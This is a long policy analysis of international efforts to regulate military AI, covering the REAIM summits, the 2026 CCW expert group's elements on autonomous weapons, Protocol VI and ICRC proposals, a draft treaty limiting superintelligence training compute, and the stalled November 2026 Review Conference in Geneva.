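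The second summit, in Seoul, produced a more detailed text, the Blueprint for Action, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). It calls for particular attention to decision-support systems for combat. Its endorsers agree that responsibility can never pass to machines and that staff should be able to understand and trace a system's output. They also call it especially crucial to keep human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse this one. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, about sixty countries backed each of the first two texts.

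At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 countries endorsed the joint declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Support has grown a little since. An undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine.

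Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) has the weakest support of these texts, but it comes closest to addressing the warehouse problem. It asks that decision-support systems "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement take account of training and fatigue. It also calls for legal reviews, audit trails and incident reports. An armed force that did all this would have a record of the ten seconds and might also have a rule against them. The wording on crises is much softer. States might consider "crisis-communication arrangements" on a voluntary basis and as appropriate.

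The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the first summit. It asks for rigorous testing, compliance with international law, and systems whose data and design a state's own defence staff can audit (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). The first version included human control over nuclear decisions, but Washington dropped that passage in the November 2023 revision. By March 2024 the Declaration had 54 endorsing states, ten measures and plans for three working groups (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). Washington appears to have suspended that work since. Horowitz and Kahn describe the Declaration's help for other armed forces as "previously done".

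These texts have no legal force, but a defence ministry writing a policy on target-ranking software can copy much of it from them, and governments that have endorsed the same list can at least ask each other about progress.

### The argument for leaving the law alone

Several military powers, including the United States, say that existing law is enough, and they have a good case. The rules on attacks govern what an attacker does to people and buildings, whatever the technology, so they apply without amendment to attacks that use a language model. They already bind governments that would never join an AI treaty. A detailed new treaty would become outdated quickly, and a state might argue that anything the treaty left out was allowed. The officer in the warehouse case ignored an existing duty to check, so a missing rule did not cause that mistake. Many states neglect the Article 36 reviews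 they are already required to conduct, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to take new paperwork more seriously.

Existing law is mostly enough for individual strikes. States could agree that target-ranking software needs a review, and publish guidance on how much checking is feasible, without negotiating a treaty. The ICRC also starts from existing law for decision-support systems, though it accepts that states may need new instruments to reinforce it. Its call for binding rules, which it repeated in March (ICRC, 2026), concerns autonomous weapons.

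But lawyers apply humanitarian law to one attack at a time. An armed force could strike hundreds of targets a day, each lawfully, and still frighten its enemy into handing more decisions to software. The law also doesn't stop two rivals from racing to deploy models, as long as each does its legal reviews. If both then get bad advice from their models in a crisis, lawyers have no attack to judge until one side launches one.

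Secrecy weakens the law even where its content is clear. Whether an officer took feasible precautions depends on what he knew and could have found out. The evidence is the prompt, the model's answer and the log of how long he looked at it, all stored on the attacker's classified network. No rule expressly obliges the attacker to keep that log or show it to anyone. After the Minab school strike, outsiders could not establish whether a model had been involved. A binding duty to keep such records and open them to an investigation might have helped them, whereas a new promise to obey humanitarian law would not have.

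## Would the rules drafted for autonomous weapons cover generative AI?

The rules drafted for autonomous weapons would cover only some military uses of generative AI. The closest thing to a draft treaty on military AI is a set of elements on lethal autonomous weapons that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements would cover a drone whose onboard model picks its own targets and attacks them. They would not cover the software in the warehouse example, which ranks targets for an officer to approve, or a model that advises a president in a crisis. In the last week of talks, the group also cut several requirements that are very important for generative models.

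### How the group reached a text

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group a mandate that left open whether the elements it drafted would become binding, so states could negotiate wording without committing themselves. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft that delegates called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already has the outline of a treaty. It characterises the weapon, states which law applies, sets prohibitions and limits on use, and ends with duties to reduce risk and hold people accountable.

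The final session opened on 31 August 2026 with a newer draft from July, and the chair circulated another on 3 September. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could put the whole package in jeopardy, according to the automatic transcript of that day's debate, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). More deletions followed, and on Friday evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that the date has not changed. The group finished early on Saturday morning.

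A week later, Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

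The elements are not binding. In November the CCW's Review Conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Still, future negotiators will probably start from wording that no party to the convention blocked.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Identifying a target means recognising what an object is, such as a rocket launcher. Selecting it means choosing that launcher for attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

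Diplomats argued for two years about the word "identify". A 2025 draft quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* had only "select and engage", as does the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Sari (2026) compares with the chair's wording. Adding "identify" narrows the characterisation, because a weapon must then be able to identify, select and engage to count.

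Suppose a model at headquarters recognises rocket launchers in satellite pictures and sends their descriptions to a drone, which chooses one and attacks it. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon if the characterisation requires only that a weapon select and attack targets. If the weapon must also identify them, the drone's owner could argue that it falls outside the characterisation because it never identified anything. The best reply is that the characterisation covers "functionally integrated" components, so a model and a drone that work together to find and attack targets form one system.

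States also disagreed over the word "lethal". It comes from the group's mandate, but Panama objected that it has no basis in humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. South Korea wanted to limit the characterisation to systems that use lethal force, according to a United Nations transcript from early in the last week. Ireland and New Zealand opposed this. The compromise kept "lethal" in the name and added that a system counts even if people can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. Without that addition, a state could have kept a weapon outside the rules by declaring that it was only for attacking radars.

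A few hours before adoption, the chair put the group's understanding of this paragraph on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", not its primary function or what it was designed for. That reading could cover general-purpose models, even though their developers could truthfully say they designed them to answer questions and write code.

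The chair also clarified a sentence, absent from the December text, that excludes weapons whose targets people have already chosen. The usual example is a fire-and-forget missile, which homes in on a ship after the crew has picked it. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, because the longer a weapon travels, the more out of date the operator's assessment becomes. The draft exempted attacks on a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh and others wanted "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each one. The chair kept his wording but recorded that the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack, it counts as autonomous.

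### Two tiers of rules

The part on applicable law caused less trouble. In the December version, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and imposes duties on states and people, "not on machines". Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and public conscience, so a model's novelty does not exempt its use from the law.

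The rules that follow use what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which bans weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulates the rest. The December text prohibited the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully. It also prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States were to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply.

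Most of this restates existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked to go further with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a second rule that would have limited the remaining weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day, which may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it.

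Neither addition made it into the final text, and the group also weakened the prohibitions it already had. On 3 September the chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and he thought "should" would make existing obligations look optional. The ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects was also dropped, and the ICRC and Brazil both expressed regret about this at the preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer mentions design and development, and that it refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts covered all international law. France and Spain still find two tiers in the text, while Cuba complained that it did not reflect them.

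Losing the rule on unforeseeable effects matters more for a generative model than for an old homing missile, because the model can produce different plans from the same instruction on different days. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, so states can't claim that the deletion made unpredictable weapons lawful. But critics of such a weapon can no longer cite an agreed sentence that applied that law directly to autonomous systems. The references to design mattered because the company that trains a model determines much of the model's behaviour long before an officer uses it.

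### Is human control already a legal duty?

The December text said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure compliance with international law. It said states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate a weapon in time or build in a way for it to disable itself. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.

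No article of humanitarian law expressly requires human control of a weapon. Some argue that the law implies this duty because its rules on attacks impose obligations on people. A commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and can't do this for an attack that they neither understand nor limit. On this view, a treaty clause on human control would only state explicitly what the law already requires.

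The opposing argument is that the law regulates what happens to people and buildings. If a weapon could reliably distinguish tanks from buses, its user might comply with the law without supervising each attack. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance but that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. The United States wanted flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

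If the duty already exists, it would bind even states that never join a treaty. It would also apply, at least in principle, to an officer who approves a target list generated by a model, because the same law governs the resulting attack. A new duty would bind only the treaty's parties, and only for the systems the treaty names.

The adopted text leaves the question open. States recognise in it the need for "control and human judgement" to uphold the law, which both camps can accept. Italy said that people may exercise these directly or indirectly. Read broadly, "indirectly" could cover an engineer who set the target parameters months earlier.

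The group also cut back the practical measures. Norway said that the final text lists only some of them and omits the rule that a person must authorise material changes to the mission or targets. The group apparently dropped that rule in the last few hours, since Türkiye was still explaining on Friday afternoon how it understood a paragraph on the subject. The ICRC concluded that the report restates general principles without turning them into guidance for those who develop and use the weapons. It called this "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end".

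### Testing, accountability and a reservation

The December text also listed duties that span a weapon's whole life. Under it, states should review the weapon's legality, review it again after modifications with a significant impact, test the weapon in realistic conditions and train its operators. They should also try to prevent biased data and automation bias. By July the draft also included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct what a system did, and explainability means that someone can say why the system did it.

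Some delegations objected that these four were not agreed terms of humanitarian law. On 3 September the chair tried to keep them by adding clarifications, but none remained in the text after the final night. The duty to review modified weapons was also removed. The United States said afterwards that the group had needed more time to settle when and how such reviews should happen.

There is a reasonable case for caution about requiring explainability, because nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a given output. A strict rule would keep such models out of weapons, and states that want them there would refuse to sign. But Norway told the preparatory meeting that the weapons should remain "adequately explainable and traceable", which demands less than a full explanation. Dropping reviews after modification is harder to defend, because a short edit to a weapon's instructions could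 change what it attacks, much as short additions to the prompt changed the results of Elbaum and Panter's war game.

More of the language on accountability survived. The final report affirms that people cannot transfer responsibility for decisions about these weapons to a machine. The December draft also required understandable controls, training and internal procedures for investigating incidents. Some of those requirements may have become vaguer, since the chair trimmed one of the last paragraphs on 3 September to avoid "interfering in internal matters". Mexico later said it would have liked stronger results on traceability and accountability.

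Türkiye recorded a long reservation on the afternoon before adoption. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It denied that its acceptance showed that the rules were customary law, and said that human control did not mean constant direct control. It also said that the report did not require states to share source code or training data. Lack of access to these would be a serious obstacle to inspecting a generative model. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

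A week later, Panama guarded against the opposite risk by saying that the elements were not binding and that nobody could interpret them in a way that conflicted with existing law, especially the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

### Testing the text on three systems

A crew might launch a drone with a spoken order to destroy enemy air defences. The onboard model turns the order into a search plan, recognises a radar vehicle and attacks it. The characterisation would cover this drone because the weapon and the model work as one system that can do all three tasks alone, and the crew named only a category of target. It doesn't matter that the model is generative or that its developer trained it as an office assistant.

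Suppose the model revises its plan in flight and classifies a truck carrying a generator as part of the air defences. Under the December text, states would have had to prevent significant changes to the mission without human intervention. Under the July draft, they would also have had to ensure that the drone selected its targets predictably. Since the final cuts, a lawyer would have to rely on general humanitarian law, the surviving provisions on control and the remaining duty to make the drone's effects understandable.

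The result would probably also change if the crew picked out one particular column of vehicles and sent the same drone after it, because the drone would then fall under the exception for a specific group of targets. This is hard to reconcile with the chair's statement that capability is decisive, since the drone's capabilities are the same in both cases.

The target-ranking model in the warehouse example falls outside the rules drafted for autonomous weapons because it produces a list, which isn't a weapon, and a person intervenes before anyone attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools by their capacity to select a target without human intervention. The article calls it striking that the meaning of "selection" received so little attention.

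In the everyday sense, the warehouse model did most of the selecting, since the officer only glanced at its top entry. The December text sets no minimum for what counts as human intervention, so an armed force could stay outside the rules by adding an approval button. Its claim to be outside them would be weaker if the model's list went straight to a missile battery that fired unless an officer objected within a minute, because the model and the battery would look like a single system that can attack without anyone intervening.

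The most worrying case combines the list with the drones. An officer skims the forty entries and approves them all, and forty drones leave to find and attack the listed targets. The ranking model falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it is not a weapon. The drones' owner could argue that the drones fall outside it too, because a person determined the specific group of targets. A critic could answer that the officer merely accepted the model's choice, and that the chair's recorded understanding requires personnel to determine the group "themselves". Both readings are defensible, but if the owner's were accepted, software could choose all forty targets and carry out all forty attacks, and no part of the process would count as an autonomous weapon.

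A model that drafts options for a leader in a crisis falls well outside the characterisation, because it has no weapon attached and may never name a target. If fighting has not started, the humanitarian rules on attacks do not apply. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so advice about a nuclear threat would be outside its scope even during a war.

### What a decision-support clause would have to add

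Military AI beyond weapons was a marginal topic in these talks. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists it as part of a lunchtime side event on 1 September. At the preparatory meeting, the Egyptian organisation Maat for Peace called for rules on other military uses of AI alongside bans on unacceptable weapons.

Negotiators could reuse some of the December text almost word for word. Its measures on automation bias, understandable controls, training and incident investigations are as relevant to software that draws up target lists as they are to drones. Others, such as self-destruct mechanisms and limits on the area of operation, make no sense for software that gives advice.

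The main addition would be a clause that defines what the rules cover by whether people use the software's output to choose targets or estimate civilian harm, rather than by whether a weapon can act alone. The rules would then cover Maven when it helps an analyst find targets, but not when a marine uses it to file a situation report.

The clause would also need to define approval. At a minimum, the officer should be able to see the evidence behind each entry, have time to examine it and be free to reject it. Another sentence could close the gap in the drone example by stating that a person's approval of a list written by software does not by itself mean that the person determined the targets. Armed forces could still use the list, but a quick approval would not exempt the drones from the rules on autonomous weapons.

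States would find it harder to agree on reviews after changes to the model or its instructions, since they couldn't agree on such reviews even for weapons. Governments that accepted the present text only because it was narrow could also withdraw their support if its scope were widened.

A clause of this kind would still not cover AI that gives advice in a crisis, which may cause harm before there is a target or a war. Rules for such AI would have to apply in peacetime and cover advice on nuclear weapons, so states would need to negotiate them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

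## What binding agreements have been proposed?

Diplomats, campaigners and researchers have proposed several binding agreements relevant to military AI, but none of those compared here is specifically about military generative AI. The most complete drafts cover either autonomous weapons or the training of superhuman AI. Other proposals would clearly cover software that ranks targets for an officer, like the model in the warehouse example, but they consist of definitions and recommendations that someone would still have to turn into treaty articles.

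### A sixth protocol on weapons

A group of mostly Latin American states wants to add a sixth protocol to the CCW, alongside those on landmines, blinding lasers and other weapons. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the group then had ten members and asked for bans on fully autonomous weapons and on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Argentina and ten other states then submitted a three-page text, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). The Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva described its aim as preventing machines and algorithms from taking over life-or-death decisions. The group submitted another version with 14 sponsors in 2023, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

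The 2022 text applies to weapons that select, target and engage without human intervention. It would require "meaningful human control", defined as enough human judgement that people remain responsible for decisions about a weapon and can supervise it or abort its operation. States would have to review a weapon again after any change to its effects or use, including changes caused by its own learning. They would also have to register and track their autonomous weapons and be open about how they develop them. The elements that states adopted in September 2026 are much less demanding and no longer include a duty to review modified weapons.

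The draft's central ban is weakened by requiring two conditions. The weapon's autonomous functions must be designed for attacks outside meaningful human control, and its use must also break humanitarian law or offend public conscience. Because "and" joins these conditions, a state could argue that it may build a weapon outside human control as long as the weapon hits only lawful targets. The draft's next paragraph would still oblige that state to take measures to keep control of the weapon, but a state can more easily claim to have taken measures than to have complied with a ban.

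A less prominent clause, which would probably affect generative AI most, would require states to ensure that weapons "do not rely on data sets that can perpetuate or amplify social biases". The internet text used to train large language models contains common prejudices, so a strict reading would bar these models from weapons. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since they submitted the text three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

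Enforcement would be almost entirely national. Each state would pass its own laws against violations, report once a year on its compliance and attend an annual conference. States would settle disagreements by consulting each other. The draft has no inspectors and no body that could rule on a breach. It lets the parties add a technical annex and update it regularly, which would help the treaty keep up with changes in software.

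The ban on targeting people that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 leaves less room for argument. It would forbid states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile, the description it compares with its sensor data, otherwise represents people. The ban would therefore outlaw a drone whose onboard model was instructed to find men with rifles, however accurate the model was, but not a drone that targets tanks, even though it would kill the crew.

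The ICRC gives several reasons for singling out weapons that target people. A fighter who is wounded, sick or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could operate without the risk of attacking such people. It also expects that police forces would use these weapons where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and terrorists would obtain them. A better model might learn to recognise a surrender, but that would not reduce the other two dangers.

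The ICRC's other proposed rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A warehouse becomes a military objective only through its use, so no autonomous drone could attack the one in the earlier example, even while it still held rockets. The ICRC's additions and Protocol VI, like the elements of September 2026, would not cover a target list that a person approves or advice to leaders in a crisis.

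The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), which support these rules, both called on the CCW's Review Conference to start negotiating a new protocol, and the ICRC wanted the negotiations held in 2027. The conference promised only to elaborate a possible accord by 2028.

Governments that oppose new bans mostly argue that humanitarian law already rules out the worst weapons and that a ban would also deprive them of useful ones. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea submitted rival draft articles, listed by UNODA, on how to comply with existing law. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) replies that it doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons, and that common rules would spare developers costly redesigns and legal risk. This argument should appeal to a company that hopes to sell one design in many countries, but is less likely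 to persuade an army that expects to fight large numbers of infantry and is not legally barred from targeting them.

### Military AI beyond weapons

A treaty would need a broader definition than "autonomous weapon" to cover the target list itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues at Harvard and the US Army War College, proposes extra oversight for military systems that meet two conditions. First, the system must depend on machine learning in a way that brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain or escalating unpredictably. Second, at least one of its AI functions must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

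This definition sorts systems differently from the CCW's text. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the late 1980s, flies around until it detects a radar and then crashes into it, without a person picking the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave such weapons to older rules because their simple tracking functions behave predictably. But they would include Maven and Lavender, which leave the formal decision to people. They also list two language models for command work, Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese military's ChatBIT.

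Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that labels like "human-in-the-loop" don't describe how systems behave in use. Commanders may defer to faulty planning advice, and some drones switch between human approval and automatic attack during a mission. This answers an objection an armed force could make, that advice is harmless as long as an officer decides. The warehouse example supports their argument, since the officer who approved the strike had looked at the entry for ten seconds.

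The definition is less clear about advice in a crisis. A model that recommends a missile strike to a president is advising on lethal force, but a government could deny that a chatbot that only answers questions has any autonomy. A recommendation to raise the alert level might not count as advice on lethal force, although it could start the spiral of warnings described earlier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer their definition as a basis for policy, so treaty drafters would have to settle these cases.

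In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, Ullah and Sohail (2025) call for a binding treaty on AI in general, with tiered obligations, annexes for particular sectors and a Global AI Observatory. Their argument is mostly about civilian harms. Companies can move to countries with weak rules, and someone harmed by an AI system in the European Union may have a legal remedy that someone harmed by the same system elsewhere lacks. They also warn that poorer countries have to live with rules and products they did not help design.

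Ullah and Sohail mention military use only briefly, but they criticise the Council of Europe's convention for its national security opt-outs, so an annex on defence would fit their argument. The main text could require every state to control the risks of the AI it uses, and the annex could define what that means for armed forces. Tiers would let the duties increase with the danger. A unit that used a model to draft leave schedules might have no duties, while a headquarters that used the same model to rank targets would have to test it and keep records. Ullah and Sohail call their ideas "design pathways", and a defence annex would need far more detail about military systems than their civilian examples provide.

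*Responsible by Design* (September 2025) deals directly with military AI. It is the main report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government set up after the first REAIM summit. It recommends building legal and ethical requirements into weapons and decision-support software from the start and keeping to them throughout a system's life. The report gives governments guidance but contains no draft treaty. The same is true of *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, which recommends AI governance centred on the United Nations.

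A wide convention would face the same resistance that led the European Union and the Council of Europe to leave defence out of their AI laws. Governments will discuss rules for software used in hiring much more readily than rules for classified targeting software. Ullah and Sohail acknowledge the political and technical hurdles but argue that having no treaty would be far worse. Most states might accept that, but a leading military power would still ask what it gains from the defence annex. The annex would probably be worth signing only if that power had a believable promise that its rivals would keep the same rules.

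### Limits on the models themselves

A treaty could also limit the most powerful models regardless of who uses them. The fullest draft of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns that AI could cause human extinction. Article I would forbid parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until developers could build such AI safely, which might take decades.

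Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the draft limits compute instead. The measure is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state must report the training run in advance and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
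- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit is slightly lower than the compute used to train some leading models of 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Because many older models exceed the limit and anyone can download some of them, the draft lets people keep using these models but forbids more than 10²³ operations of further training.

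The draft also limits unmonitored hardware, because limits on operations would be hard to enforce if anyone could train a model in secret. States would have 120 days to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second. A training run at that speed would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years.

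Better training methods would gradually make a fixed limit on training compute less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a model trained just below the limit would match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. They therefore propose restricting research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips as well, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

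Power would lie with an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, while all other parties could only make recommendations, so they could be bound by changes they opposed. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site only if the council agreed unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the information the inspectors collect and letting each gather its own intelligence.

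The agreement would bind defence ministries as well as companies, but it would have little effect on the military uses seen so far. An army could still rank targets with any model that already existed, and could usually adapt the model too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment, so training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion fragments of military text would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 4% of the amount that requires approval. The draft's definition of training methods also excludes prompting, although prompts made a great difference in the war games.

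The agreement would keep much more capable models from reaching armed forces later. That could matter a great deal for cyber operations, where developers have already reported models carrying out most of the work of an attack. It could also spare governments an arms race over systems that nobody knows how to control.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the United States and China were not worried enough to sign the agreement. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. That argument depends on governments accepting a risk estimate on which experts disagree widely. They also suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

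Enforcement could itself cause a war. If sanctions and other pressure failed, Article XII would let a party sabotage or bomb the AI hardware of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, even if that state had never joined. The article invokes self-defence under the UN Charter, but training a model is not an armed attack. The parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues answer that force would be a last resort, that the attacker would have to announce its aims and the conditions for stopping, and that an explicit threat deters violators better than a vague one. The threat might well deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power that refused to join could be more dangerous in the short run than the AI project it was meant to stop.

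The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is a much shorter proposal. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Their examples include putting AI in charge of nuclear launches and using weapons that kill without meaningful human control. These limits would cover some of the most dangerous military uses of generative AI, however much compute went into the model. But they could still allow software that proposes targets or drafts a president's options, because a person would make the decision. A sceptic could also say that states will readily agree to limits that nobody can check. The call asks for robust enforcement but leaves governments to design it.

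### Protocol, stand-alone treaty or framework?

Most of these ideas could take more than one legal form, and the form affects who can block an agreement and how quickly its rules can change.

A CCW protocol would start with an established membership, regular meetings and years of work on definitions. It would suit the ICRC's proposed ban, which concerns conventional weapons in war, but not rules on crisis advice, which fall outside the CCW. Any one state could block the protocol.

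Negotiators of a stand-alone treaty can choose their own subject and voting rules. Governments frustrated with the CCW banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty can still help, because a ban makes a weapon harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. It would help less with target-ranking software. Armed forces adopt that software largely to act faster than their rivals, so limits those rivals reject would be hard to sustain. The superintelligence draft is also a stand-alone treaty, but it depends on the two leading AI powers joining at the start.

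A framework convention would cope best with changing technology, but military powers could easily decline military rules placed in a separate protocol. Putting the rules in an annex might keep those powers out of the whole convention, because an annex is normally part of the treaty and binds every state that joins.

Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already controlled, and the change binds even the states that voted against it. Parties to an AI treaty could keep its testing standards up to date the same way. But few defence ministries would let other countries outvote them on how to test their software, so negotiators might have to restrict such votes to technical details.

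| Proposal | What it would bind | Form and forum | Enforcement | Reach over military generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and ten other states | Autonomous weapons | CCW protocol | National laws, annual reports | Models inside autonomous weapons |
| ICRC | Autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that target people | Additions to a binding instrument, preferably a CCW protocol | Left to negotiators | Models inside autonomous weapons |
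| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | AI that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force | Definition that a treaty could adopt | Left to governments | Weapons and target-ranking software; crisis advice unclear |
| Ullah and Sohail | AI in general | Global treaty with sector annexes | Binding duties, with a Global AI Observatory | Would depend on a defence annex |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain | Nothing; advice to governments and developers | Expert report | None | Weapons and decision support |
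| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, AI chips and some research | Stand-alone treaty led by the United States and China | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Future powerful models; hardly any current use |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | The most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI | International agreement of unspecified form | Demanded but not designed | Nuclear launch decisions and uncontrolled weapons |

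## Why is it so hard for states to agree?

Most governments say they want rules on military AI, but the few that lead in the technology mostly don't want binding ones, and the CCW's consensus rule lets any one of them block an agreement. Leading powers use this veto because they fear giving up an advantage that their rivals keep. States can avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, but removing that fear is much harder.

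In November 2026 the CCW's parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons overlap only partly with generative AI, but they should be easier to agree on, because diplomats have discussed them for more than a decade and a weapon is easier to define than software that ranks targets.

### Five days in Geneva

The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. At the previous one, in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and the conference sent the subject back to experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. By 2026 the expert group had agreed on its set of elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama therefore proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times'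 *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

The conference stalled on its first morning, 16 November, when Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The parties could not adopt an agenda without Russia's consent. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, sent delegates into informal consultations. Six hours later he still had no solution, although Russia's representative had promised "full, positive and constructive support", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

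Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026) reported that Moscow accused the EU of irresponsible behaviour. Before the conference, Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had described the quarrel as a Russian attempt to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in that war. These motives have little to do with the wording of a treaty, but a state that can block an agenda can hold up any subject for any reason.

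Delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. On Thursday the Russians kept asking for changes to the draft report, some of them in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. When the talks overran on Friday, delegates had to leave the main hall. They gathered around Russia's representative before midnight, and fifteen of them later bargained on a staircase.

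HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* also describes a draft agreement seen by the news agency AFP. The draft would have opened negotiations on a "framework protocol". This protocol would essentially have codified the humanitarian law that already applies to autonomous weapons and explored ways to implement it, with new rules only "where appropriate". The seven states would have got their negotiations, but no promise of a new ban.

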